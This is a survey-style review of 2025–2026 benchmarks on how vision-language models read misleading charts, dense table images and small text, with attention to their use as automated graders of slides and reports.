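In *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, Yang and Chen (2025) tested whether a newer model or a better prompt would fix these failures. They chose 107 hard CHART-6 items, mostly those GPT-4V had failed on every attempt: 11 from GGR, 11 from VLAT, 25 from CALVI and 30 each from HOLF and HOLF-Multi. GPT-5 and GPT-4o answered each item five times under each of three prompts. The first prompt used the original CHART-6 instructions, the second contained only the question, and the third added a description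 of the chart's layout that GPT-5 had written without mentioning any values.

GPT-5 scored about 20 to 40 points higher than GPT-4o, depending on the test. On the multiple-choice tests, its odds of a correct answer were about 4.3 times GPT-4o's. It got more than 80% of the GGR items and nearly 80% of the VLAT items right. On the only GGR item it failed every time, the stored answer was 25, but GPT-5 answered 24, which matches the drawn bar more closely.

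The prompts made little difference overall. But the layout descriptions hurt GPT-5 on numerical questions, cutting its advantage over GPT-4o by about 90%.

Because Yang and Chen picked items that GPT-4V had failed, almost any other model would have looked better than GPT-4V on them. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is fairer and supports the claim that the model mattered more than the prompt. But none of the three prompts warned that a chart might be misleading, so the study doesn't show whether such a warning helps. GPT-5 still did poorly on the CALVI items.

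On ordinary chart questions, models have since caught up with people. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rewrote VLAT with new charts and questions so that models could not rely on remembered answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.7%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. Claude's score is too low because it often explained its choice when the prompt asked for a single letter, and the scoring script marked those replies wrong. Each model beat the published human scores on at least 40 of the 53 questions, though those scores came from the original version. One exception was reading a value off a scatterplot, which each model got right at most a third of the time.

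### Misled without a warning

*Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a deceptive design, such as a misleading axis. The models received a neutral question, such as how large the difference between two bars is, and chose from seven ordered options. The researchers measured how many steps each answer was from the correct option. To separate the effect of the deceptive design from ordinary mistakes, they subtracted the error on the sound chart from the error on the deceptive one.

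The table shows the average increase in error, in steps, for five of the ten models. The last row shows how many of the ten changed their answers by a statistically significant amount.

| Model | Inverted axis | Truncated axis | Dual axis | Stretched or squashed chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
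| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Models affected, of ten | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Inverted axes misled the models by far the most. Mistaking a moderate rise for a moderate fall is an error of four steps, so an average error near 2 is consistent with a model reversing the trend in half of such charts and reading the rest correctly. Truncated axes shifted answers less, and hardly changed those of the two Gemini models. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), a smaller study by the same group, also found inverted axes the most harmful, and they affected all ten models it tested. Stretched and squashed charts affected nine models in that study but only one in the larger follow-up, so the evidence on them is mixed.

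Mahbub and colleagues then tried a two-step method. The model first wrote out the chart's structure, including the axis ranges, and answered using both this record and the image. GPT-4o's extra error on inverted axes fell from 1.97 steps to 1.35, which is still large. Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse overall. In one case it recorded that the axis was inverted and then answered as though it were not.

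These models were no longer the strongest by the time the study appeared. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, some of them much newer, on 140 tasks that required a decision based on a chart. In each task, the model operated a browser, looked at a chart on a dashboard and submitted a form, for example to send the region with the highest figure for priority review. Each task had two versions that differed only in the chart.

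Average success fell from 77.4% with sound charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful on the misleading charts, dropped from 85.0% to 54.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 83.6% to 51.4%. In 689 cases, a model completed the task with the sound chart but failed with the misleading one, and in 616 of those it chose the action that fit the false impression.

The 34-point drop reflects other faults as well as axis errors. Of the 140 misleading charts, 62 had a fault in the axis or scale: 19 had a reversed direction, 17 an unsuitable scale function such as a logarithm, 14 dual axes and 12 an unsuitable range. Most of the others had misleading annotations or showed a selective part of the data. Li and colleagues don't break the success rates down by type, so it remains unclear how well the newest models handle each kind of bad axis. There is least evidence for logarithmic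 axes, which Mahbub and colleagues left out.

How often a model succeeded with sound charts was almost unrelated to the share of those successes it kept when the charts were misleading (a correlation of −0.07 across the 13 models). A developer therefore can't infer from a good chart-reading score that a model won't be misled by a bad axis.

### Asked to look for the fault

Li and colleagues warned six models that the chart might be misleading and told them to verify its axes, scales and labels. Across the six, success on the misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%. GPT-5.5 improved considerably, but several others barely changed or got worse. In a separate trial, they gave GPT-5.4 a seven-step procedure that included inspecting the axis ranges and tick spacing. With the procedure, the model completed 20 of the 140 misleading tasks after previously failing them, but it failed 17 that it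 had previously completed.

Those models still had another task to finish, but a prompt can also make fault-finding the whole task and list the possible faults. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026) calls this targeted detection. In what it calls open-ended detection, the model must decide unaided whether anything is wrong. Earlier research on GPT-4 models, summarised in *MisVisFix* (2025), found that defining the possible faults improved detection significantly.

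Newer models have remained unreliable even when given definitions of the faults to look for. Seto and colleagues gave their three models a list of faults with definitions and asked which ones applied to each of 2,855 misleading charts. They also included 285 charts whose faults they had removed, for which the correct answer was an empty list. An answer scored 1 if it named only the intended fault, and one third if it also named two others.

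The charts covered 57 combinations of fault and chart type. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median score at or near 1 in 21 of them, compared with six for GPT-5.2 Pro and two for Gemini 3 Flash. But Claude's median was zero in 20 others, so it missed the intended fault in at least half of those charts. The models did better than average at naming reversed axes and worse at naming unsuitable scale ranges and scale functions. The dataset had no dual-axis charts.

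The models also found many faults in the 285 corrected charts. Claude named 250, GPT-5.2 Pro named 418, and Gemini 3 Flash named 625, which is more than two per chart. Some of these objections may be fair, since the most common complaint was that the chart was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. But Gemini's next most common complaint was an unsuitable scale range, which is the kind of fault a grader would be asked to catch.

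Purpose-built detectors have the same problem. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) tested trained classifiers that received a chart image together with axis data extracted by another model. On real bar, line and pie charts, the classifiers caught 92% of the misleading ones, with 74.6% precision and 72.8% accuracy. These figures imply that the classifiers also flagged about 70% of the sound charts.

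### Noticing an unsuitable axis when grading

A judge can read a chart with a misleading axis correctly and still grade it wrongly. Suppose the axis on the revenue slide starts at $48 million. The bars for 2024 ($50 million) and 2025 ($56 million) then rise 2 and 8 units, so 2025 looks four times as large as 2024. If the values are printed above the bars, a judge can read them and confirm that they match the 12% in the title, but it gives a false pass if it accepts the criterion "the chart presents growth fairly". To grade that criterion correctly, it must check where the axis starts, even though the prompt doesn't mention the axis, and lower the grade. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-zero score on truncated axes shows that such axes rarely changed its answers, but doesn't show whether it would have marked a chart down for having one.

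A judge that relies on how the marks look can also fail correct work. If a slide's title correctly says that users doubled, but the chart uses a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000, the judge may reject the title because the difference in height is small.

No single rule about axes covers every chart. Analysts routinely start the axis of a share-price line chart above zero, because readers follow the line's movement rather than compare heights from a baseline. A judge that penalised every such axis would fail many sound charts. It has to consider the type of chart and the claim the chart supports, and the criterion "the axes are appropriate" on its own gives no guidance on either.

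A narrower criterion, such as "the value axis of the bar chart starts at zero", requires the judge to read only one label, though Li, Mahbub, Seto and their colleagues did not test that question on its own. Such a criterion helps only if the rubric's writer anticipated that fault, and listing many possible faults brings back the false alarms that Seto and colleagues found.

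## Benchmarks on images of dense tables

A judge can read the values in a table directly instead of estimating them from the height of a bar. But it has to find the right cell among dozens or hundreds that look alike, and follow a row across the page without slipping onto the next one.

Suppose the revenue slide comes with an appendix table that has 24 products down the side, eight quarters across the top and a row of totals at the bottom. To check that revenue was $56 million in 2025, a judge has to find the last four totals and add them up. To check those totals as well, it has to read the 96 cells above them.

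### WildTableBench

Many table benchmarks use clean images that software generates from a text version of the table. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 402 images that people had posted online, including screenshots, scans and photographs. Business and finance tables make up 44% of them, and the rest include timetables, sports results and medical reports. The researchers removed tables with too little structure, so the collection leans towards complicated ones.

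Five university students wrote the 928 questions, mostly by rewriting or replacing drafts from GPT-5.2. Each of the 21 models received an image and a question and gave a free-form answer, which GPT-5.2 then compared with the reference answer. In four random samples of 50 responses, GPT-5.2 agreed with human graders about 96% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

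| Category | Example of a task | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-level | Give the value in cell G11 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 51.7 |
| Numerical | Find the product with the third-highest revenue | 71.9 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Verification | Decide whether a stated total is true or false | 71.6 | 56.7 | 61.2 |
| Hypothetical | Recalculate a total after removing some rows | 75.3 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
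| Colour | Add up the cells with a yellow background | 55.8 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| All questions | | 67.9 | 46.6 | 45.7 |

None of the other 18 models reached 50% either. Kimi K2.5 came closest with 49.9%, while GPT-4o scored 5.7% and the weakest model, a small version of Qwen3-VL, scored 4.1%.

These scores seem to leave out some of the questions. Every model's score on transcription questions is a multiple of one thirtieth, which implies 30 such questions. The same arithmetic for the other 16 question types gives 755 questions in total, and the overall scores fit that number. With 755 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the order of the models between 45% and 50% is not very reliable.

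Image size may also have lowered some models' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lower of Anthropic's two image size limits, so the API would have shrunk any screenshot over that limit before the model read it.

Models also scored higher with more reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised Kimi K2.5's score by 15.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash scored 49.4% at high effort but 40.5% at minimal effort, which cost only $0.0017 per question. Turning reasoning down to save money on a large training run should therefore lead to more misread tables.

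### Results on later models

Huang and colleagues' leaderboard listed the same 21 models in May 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the scores above no longer measure the best available judge.

*PointerBench* (2026) tests whether models can point to the right place on a computer screen, and one of its tasks, Sheets, uses spreadsheets. GPT-5 scored 35.2% on that task, GPT-5.5 scored 72.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored 92.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 98.8%. The leading models have become much better at finding a position in a spreadsheet, but this is indirect evidence that they read tables better, because a model can point to a cell and still misread it.

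Cheaper models remain far behind, with GPT-5.6 Luna Pro at 54.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored zero, but the benchmark used the raw coordinates from newly tested Gemini models without converting them to its own coordinate system, so the score is probably a poor measure of how well the model reads images.

### Cells far from the headings

Huang and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on a cell's position by asking models 2,489 questions of the form "What is the exact value in cell B7?" about 50 spreadsheet images. They divided each table into ten bands of rows and ten bands of columns, then calculated each model's accuracy in each of the 100 resulting regions.

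Models generally did best near the top left and got worse towards the lower rows and right-hand columns, and this was true even of the strongest models. Several improved slightly at the bottom edge, perhaps because the last row is easier to pick out than one in the middle.

Distance from the labels is a plausible cause. To find B7, a model has to trace down from the B and across from the 7, and a longer path gives it more chances to make a mistake. Reading a table in a report requires the same tracing, with product names and dates in place of row numbers and column letters.

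It's hard to tell how large the effect is. The published maps scale each model's results from its own lowest accuracy to its highest, so a drop of 5 points would look the same as a drop of 50. Each square also covers only about 25 questions on average, so any single square is unreliable. Still, the direction of the effect is bad for grading, because professional tables tend to put the latest period or the total on the right. In the appendix table, for example, the 2025 figures are in the four columns furthest from the product names.

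### Questions that need many cells

Huang and colleagues also sorted 643 of the questions by how many cells a model had to read. When the answer depended on one cell, Gemini 3 Pro got 83.7% right and GPT-5.2 got 65.1%. When it depended on more than 30 cells, their scores fell to 57.3% and 41.3%. The one-cell scores are rough because they come from only 43 questions.

The drop is much smaller than it would be if misreadings were spread evenly. A model with an 84% chance of reading each cell correctly, independently of the others, would get 30 cells in a row right less than 1% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's errors must therefore cluster, so that it reads some tables almost perfectly and gets others mostly wrong. Some answers, such as the name of the product with the highest revenue, can also be correct even when the model misreads a cell.

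Because of this clustering, average accuracy per cell poorly predicts how a judge will do on a particular report. The judge may check all 96 product figures correctly if it can read the table's layout, but if it can't, asking it to check fewer cells won't help much.

### Colour-coded cells

Colour questions were the hardest category for all three models in the table above. Kimi K2.5 named colours correctly 66.7% of the time, but its score dropped to 27.5% when it had to count cells of a given colour and to 35.5% when it had to combine colour with another condition or a calculation. Gemini 3 Pro didn't show the same drop.

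One of the images is a train timetable that uses colour to show which trains run on which days. The question was how many days in 2025 had a scenic train between 5 and 7 pm. The correct answer was 26, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 18, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 4 and GPT-5.2 answered 2.

Project reports often use red, amber and green cells to show each task's status. A judge with this weakness might recognise an individual red cell but miss that the summary reports three delayed tasks when the table shows five.

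### Finding the cell, reading it and reasoning from it

Huang and colleagues found that locating and recognition errors together made up most of the mistakes for nearly all the models they examined. Reasoning errors were less common. Weaker models made many more locating and recognition errors, and the increase was especially large for locating errors.

Nguyen and Okatani (2026), in *CoReTab*, found a similar pattern in a much smaller model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters that they had trained on tables. They examined 100 errors from each of three kinds of task:

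- In question answering, 72 errors came from extracting the wrong cell contents, mainly because of small text in large tables or difficult layouts. Another 22 came from faulty arithmetic logic.
- In fact verification, where the model decides whether a claim about a table is true, 76 came from cell extraction.
- In questions about a table's structure, such as its number of rows, 94 came from cell extraction.

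The set-up made it more likely that most errors would be reading errors. The model could write code to do its arithmetic, which removes many calculation mistakes. Nguyen and Okatani also limited each image to 1,024 visual tokens, less than a quarter of what newer Claude models accept, so small text would have been harder to read.

*TableVista* (2026), which tested 29 models, divides the errors differently, attributing 54% to table understanding, 29% to reasoning and calculation, and only 12% to visual perception. The disagreement may be mostly about labels, since taking a value from the wrong row could count as a failure of either perception or table understanding. *TableVision* (2026) agrees more closely with Huang and colleagues, concluding that the amount of information a model must find in the table limits its accuracy more than the number of logical steps does.

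Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided the labelling problem in *MERIT*. They connected the same language model to two visual encoders, the components of a VLM that turn images into visual tokens. One encoder was general-purpose, and the other had extra training on documents and tables. They tested both combinations on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, and repeated the test with the relevant facts supplied as text.

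| Visual encoder | Table image only | With the relevant facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 57.8% | 79.8% |
| Trained on documents and tables | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The two combinations did equally well once they had the facts, so the 14-point gap between them must come from getting those facts out of the image. Supplying the facts eliminated about half of the errors with the general-purpose encoder but about a quarter with the better encoder, and most of the better encoder's remaining errors were in reasoning. Reading errors may therefore make up a smaller share of a strong judge's mistakes in late 2026 than they did for the models in these studies.

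### True-or-false questions and guessing

The verification questions in WildTableBench are the closest to grading. One asks whether total revenue for 2026 is $5,443,860 and the growth rate is 43%. A rubric criterion such as "the table shows 2025 revenue of $56 million" requires the same kind of check.

Huang and colleagues describe verification as relatively tractable because many models score higher on it than on other categories. But a model that guesses would answer about half of true-or-false questions correctly, and would almost never guess the value in a specific cell.

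A standard correction for guessing assumes that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. Its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the score minus 1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.6%, so its *k* is 2 × 71.6% − 100%, or about 43%.

| Model | Score on verification | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 43% |
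| Seed 2.0 Pro | 68.7% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.2% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.7% | 13% |

The correction moves verification from one of Gemini 3 Pro's better categories to its worst. GPT-5.2's verification score is hardly evidence of any ability. The percentages imply that it answered 38 of just 67 questions correctly, and random guessing with a coin would do at least that well about one time in six.

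The small number of questions makes all the corrected figures uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's 43% has a margin of error of roughly 22 points. The correction also assumes that a model guesses at random when it can't work out the answer, which can't be true of every model. GPT-4o scored 23.9%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must have often given no usable verdict or favoured the wrong one. If Gemini 3 Pro also sometimes failed to give a verdict, the correction lowers its score too much.

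The results also don't separate claims that a model wrongly accepted from claims it wrongly rejected. Gemini 3 Pro got 19 of the 67 wrong, but its score doesn't show whether it would tend towards false passes or false fails as a judge.

### Tables as images and tables as text

Some of the difficulty may come from tables themselves rather than from images of them. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same table as text and as an image.

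Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025), in *Texts or Images?*, put together 1,600 questions on small and large tables. Half of the questions asked the model to retrieve a value, and half required further reasoning. With six models of up to 12 billion parameters, accuracy fell faster for images than for text as the tables grew. The results for the largest model, Qwen2-VL 72B, were different:

| Question and table size | Image | Text |
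|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, small table | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| Retrieval, large table | 75.4% | 78.9% |
| Reasoning, small table | 67.1% | 60.7% |
| Reasoning, large table | 46.5% | 46.8% |

Large tables were harder in both forms. On retrieval questions, the model scored about 12 points lower on large tables than on small ones when it read images, and 9 points lower when it read text, so most of the loss wasn't due to vision. When the same VLM read both forms, as in the table above, images had a clear advantage only for reasoning about small tables. Zhou and colleagues conclude that images work better than text for this model, but they base that on a comparison with a separate text-only model.

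Newer models show equally small differences between images and text on clean tables. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 700 questions about the same tables, given as text in three formats and as images rendered from those formats. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 65% with either images or text. GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5% and 56.1% with images and between 57.3% and 58.0% with text. The gap was wider for some smaller models, such as Gemma 3 27B, which scored about 46% with images and 53% with text. The scores are low partly because half of the questions were chosen because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had often failed them in an earlier round.

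In one study, a model even did better with images of tables than with text. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TABQAWORLD*, had Qwen3-VL 8B answer questions over several steps, rereading the table as it went. On questions about Wikipedia tables, it scored 81.8% with images and at most about 72% with JSON and Markdown, and it needed fewer steps with images. Text puts a table's cells in a single line, so two numbers in the same column can end up far apart, while an image keeps them aligned. On the other two sets of questions, the advantage of images was too small to distinguish from chance.

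A strong VLM therefore loses little by reading a clean, moderately sized table as an image. All these comparisons assume that the text version is correct, but text extracted from a multi-page PDF often isn't, since columns can end up misaligned. The model also has to read the table itself, as text or as an image, unlike in a grading design where software takes exact values from the native file.

### Tables that contain pictures

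Business tables often include logos, flags, arrows or miniature charts. *MMTABREAL* (Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 such tables and 4,021 questions about them. The average table has about 19 rows, 11 columns and 24 pictures.

Most of the models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. When the models received the whole table as an image, GPT-4o mini did best, giving the exact answer to 47.5% of the questions that named something pictured in the table. People got 84.2% of such questions right on a sample of 50 tables. When the researchers replaced every picture with a correct text description, GPT-4o mini's score rose to 66.0%, so difficulty recognising the pictures accounted for about half of its gap with people.

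GPT-4o mini scored lower on tables with multiple charts (36.4%) than on tables with a single chart (55.0%). Most of the mistakes made by people who took the test came from not recognising a logo or a face, and none came from misunderstanding the rows and columns or miscalculating.

### From web images to tables in reports

WildTableBench may understate how well a model would read a rendered report, which has none of the blur, glare or skewed angles of a photograph. *TableVista*, which rendered each question's table in several visual styles, found that even leading models were brittle under realistic visual conditions.

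Results on official publications are also much better. *HakushoBench* (2026) uses charts and tables from Japanese government white papers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.9% on it, 26 points higher than on WildTableBench, though the questions may be easier and the score covers charts as well as tables. GPT-5.1 scored only 67.9%, so clean pages alone don't guarantee accurate reading.

Models did not consistently do better on WildTableBench's spreadsheet images than on its other images, although the spreadsheet images are mostly closer to a rendered workbook. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.4% on questions about spreadsheets and 69.2% on the rest, while GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% and 46.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 did about 5 points better on spreadsheets, but Gemini 3 Flash did about 7 points worse. These results suggest that image quality isn't the main problem. Spreadsheets may contain more cells, which could cancel out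 the benefit of a cleaner image, and Huang and colleagues don't report separate scores for photographs and screenshots. Still, the results are a reason to expect models to have trouble with dense tables even when software renders them cleanly.

Tables in rendered pages and slides can also appear smaller than those in many web images, because people usually crop screenshots to the table, while a judge normally sees the entire page or slide. If an appendix table on a slide is set in 9-point type, its rows may be only 12 pixels apart in a 960 by 540 image. Even a perfectly sharp table at that size may be harder to read than a slightly blurred screenshot with rows 30 pixels apart.

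## Small text and long professional documents

The smallest text a model can read accurately depends on the model and on how much the provider shrinks the image. Even when the text is legible, the model grading the document has to find the relevant sentence, which in a long report may be a footnote several pages from the figure it qualifies.

### The smallest readable letters

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven recent models with a version of an optician's eye chart. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label against a plain grey background. A thick red ring marked the label so that the models didn't have to search for it. The codes left out look-alikes such as O and 0, and an answer counted only if all five characters were right.

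The researchers varied the height of the capital letters and the size of the image. The table shows the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which a model read half the codes.

| Model and setting | 1024 × 768 | 2048 × 1536 | 4096 × 3072 | 8000 × 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older size limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
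| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (same as default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

When the revenue slide is 960 by 540 pixels, the digits in its 9-point footnote are about 6 pixels high, just above the minimum readable size for all of these models. If PowerPoint's AutoFit feature had shrunk the footnote to 6 points, its digits would be about 4 pixels high, and the models would misread at least half of codes that small. At 1920 by 1080, the original footnote's digits are about 13 pixels high, well above the minimum for every model in the table.

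A grader needs to read more than half of the codes, but accuracy often rose from near zero to near 100% between one tested letter size and the next, so slightly taller letters can make a large difference. These figures are close to best-case because the text was black on white, marked with a ring and alone in the image. Pale grey type in a crowded table would probably have to be larger.

On the bigger images, most of the loss came from the providers' resizing. Claude's newer size limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels along each side of a very large image as its older limit does. If resizing were the only cause, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit to be equally readable. On the largest image, the measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4096-pixel image, both were about 1.55.

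Spreadsheets are the deliverables most likely to have this problem. If a wide sheet with numbers in 10-point type is rendered as a single 8000 by 6000 pixel image at 96 pixels per inch, the digits are about 9 pixels high. A person can read them by zooming in, but they would have to be 12 pixels high for Sonnet and more than 14 for Haiku. OpenAI's default setting would reject the image. All of these models could read the same sheet if it were split into several page-sized images.

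Resizing explains only some of the misreading. The service that hosts Qwen left the three smaller images at full size, yet the letter size Qwen needed to read the text still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. OpenAI's models sometimes misread even large text at the default setting, which keeps every pixel.

### How much text fits in a visual token

The results also bear on how many characters a model can recover from one visual token. At the size where Haiku reads half of the codes, a whole code is only about 20 pixels wide, so it could fit inside one of Claude's 28-pixel patches. Gemini recovers more characters per token. Gemini 3.8 Flash read letters only 0.06 of a token tall on the largest image, compared with 0.15 on the smallest. Vohra and Xu estimate that each of its tokens covers a square of roughly 60 to 70 pixels. The number of tokens per image is therefore a poor way to compare what Gemini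 and Claude can read.

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-OCR and Glyph turn long texts into images because the images take fewer tokens than the words.

A model that can make out the words in a picture may still reason about them less well than if it had received them as text. Liu and colleagues gave models the same 1,500 questions as ordinary text and as pictures of text. GPT-5.2 answered 69.5% correctly as text and 57.8% as pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. Both models now have successors, but the results show that leading models can lose very different amounts of accuracy when text is presented as a picture.

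In preliminary tests with two smaller open models, Liu and colleagues also varied the type size from 9 to 64 points in images 800 pixels wide. Both models did worst at 9 points and best at 32 to 48. At 64 points the gains levelled off or reversed slightly, because the larger type wrapped onto more lines.

To apply a criterion such as "footnotes are at least 9 points", a judge must recognise how text looks, which is a separate skill from reading it. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether models could recognise properties such as font, size and colour at four resolutions. Shrinking the images to a quarter of their original scale lowered the overall accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by more than 12 percentage points, and both models then did no better than chance at naming the type size. Doubling the scale also reduced GPT-5.2 to chance on size. Colour recognition stayed above 97% throughout,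 so a judge that correctly describes a slide's colours may still be guessing the size of its type.

### When the detail is gone

A grading model that can't read a footnote does less harm if it reports that it can't. In the eye test, the models rarely reported reading a code when its letters were less than half the smallest readable size, and no model read one correctly. This result doesn't cover letters close to the smallest readable size, where a model can make out most of a number but get one digit wrong.

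Results on real photographs were less reassuring. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos and included the option "not enough detail to tell". When a detail was lost, Claude and Gemini models both chose that option about half the time. But the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. A judge that must answer pass or fail doesn't have the "not enough detail" option.

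Sending the photo in up to nine overlapping pieces raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for Claude and Gemini. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mainly because the default setting no longer rejected the largest photos. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends the simpler step of raising the image-detail setting for small labels, dense tables and low-contrast scans.

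### Roboflow's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 but had not released the benchmark when it announced the results. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Sol scored 90.7% on reading text and 82.5% on data extraction, which means returning one requested item, such as the date on an invoice. A later Roboflow comparison page, *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Muse Spark 1.3*, gives 83.5% for extraction.

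Sol was no better at reading than GPT-5.5, the model it replaced. *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍* (钟, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives GPT-5.5's scores as 91.2% for transcription and 87.6% for extraction. The half-point difference in transcription is too small to matter, since another model's score on the same test varied by 8 points across three runs. The 5-point drop in extraction may be real. Sol could transcribe handwritten notes and read the size markings on a dirty tyre, but it failed to read the expiry date on a blister pack of pills, where the type was small, vertical, low in contrast and partly hidden by glare.

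Sol also had trouble with large images. Skalski (2026), in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, reports that when the model had to draw boxes around objects, it sometimes put them in seemingly random places, often in neat rows unrelated to the picture. OpenAI confirmed to Roboflow that Sol becomes less stable on images of around 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially at low reasoning effort. Skalski recommends cropping or shrinking such images before sending them.

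A 1920 by 1080 slide is well below that size, but a slide rendered at 3840 by 2160 is about twice that size in total pixels. A developer who doubles the resolution to make footnotes legible could therefore make this model less reliable at finding them. The failures Skalski saw were in locating objects, so it's uncertain how much they affect text.

### Partial credit for a wrong digit

Older document tests no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. DocVQA, a test from 2021, consists of questions about scanned pages, and most can be answered by finding and copying a short piece of text from the page. Even small models now do this well. Liu and colleagues report that by early 2026, two open models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, had scored 96.1 and 92.3 out of 100.

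DocVQA gives partial credit for an answer that resembles the right one. It deducts the number of characters that would have to change, divided by the length of the longer answer. If the correct answer is "$56 million" and a model replies "$58 million", one of 11 characters is wrong. The model earns 91% of the credit, even though the reply is wrong for a judge checking a revenue figure.

Roboflow's *OCR Benchmark* (2026), a newer test than the one it used in July, scores transcription and single values differently. A transcription earns credit in proportion to how many characters match, while a single value, such as a meter reading or a number plate, must match exactly. The scores below are from November 2026, at high reasoning effort. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Roboflow's *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*.

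| Model | Transcription | Exact single values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen4 Max | 94.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.3% | 46.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.2% | 38.7% |

The gap between the two categories reflects differences in their images as well as in the scoring. Many of the single values are on photographed objects such as ear tags and dial meters, which are harder to read than a rendered page. Each score also comes from a single run. The same arithmetic still applies to slides. If a model transcribes the revenue slide's footnote with "2026" in place of "2025", the transcription is about 99% accurate by character but misstates which year excludes the discontinued operations.

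### GDP.pdf

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to test models on the kind of question that people ask about documents at work. Like Chartography, it comes from Surge AI. Its 100 items are spread evenly over ten fields, including finance, insurance, construction and human resources. Each item pairs an original PDF with a question from someone who works in the field. For one item, the model must list, in order, the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, using a table that runs over several pages.

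Garre and colleagues gave each model the PDF and the question, without any tools, and ran every item five times. The expert who wrote the question also wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. A separate model grades each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The strict pass rate is the share of attempts that pass.

Of the 17 models tested by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 30.7%. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17%, and three models, including Mistral Large 3, scored 2%.

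Much of the work behind these low figures was partly correct. In an earlier set of results, Surge AI reported that GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria but passed only 25% of the items. Even Mistral Large 3 met about half of the criteria. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has published a medical item with its verdicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed the item because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype of a disease.

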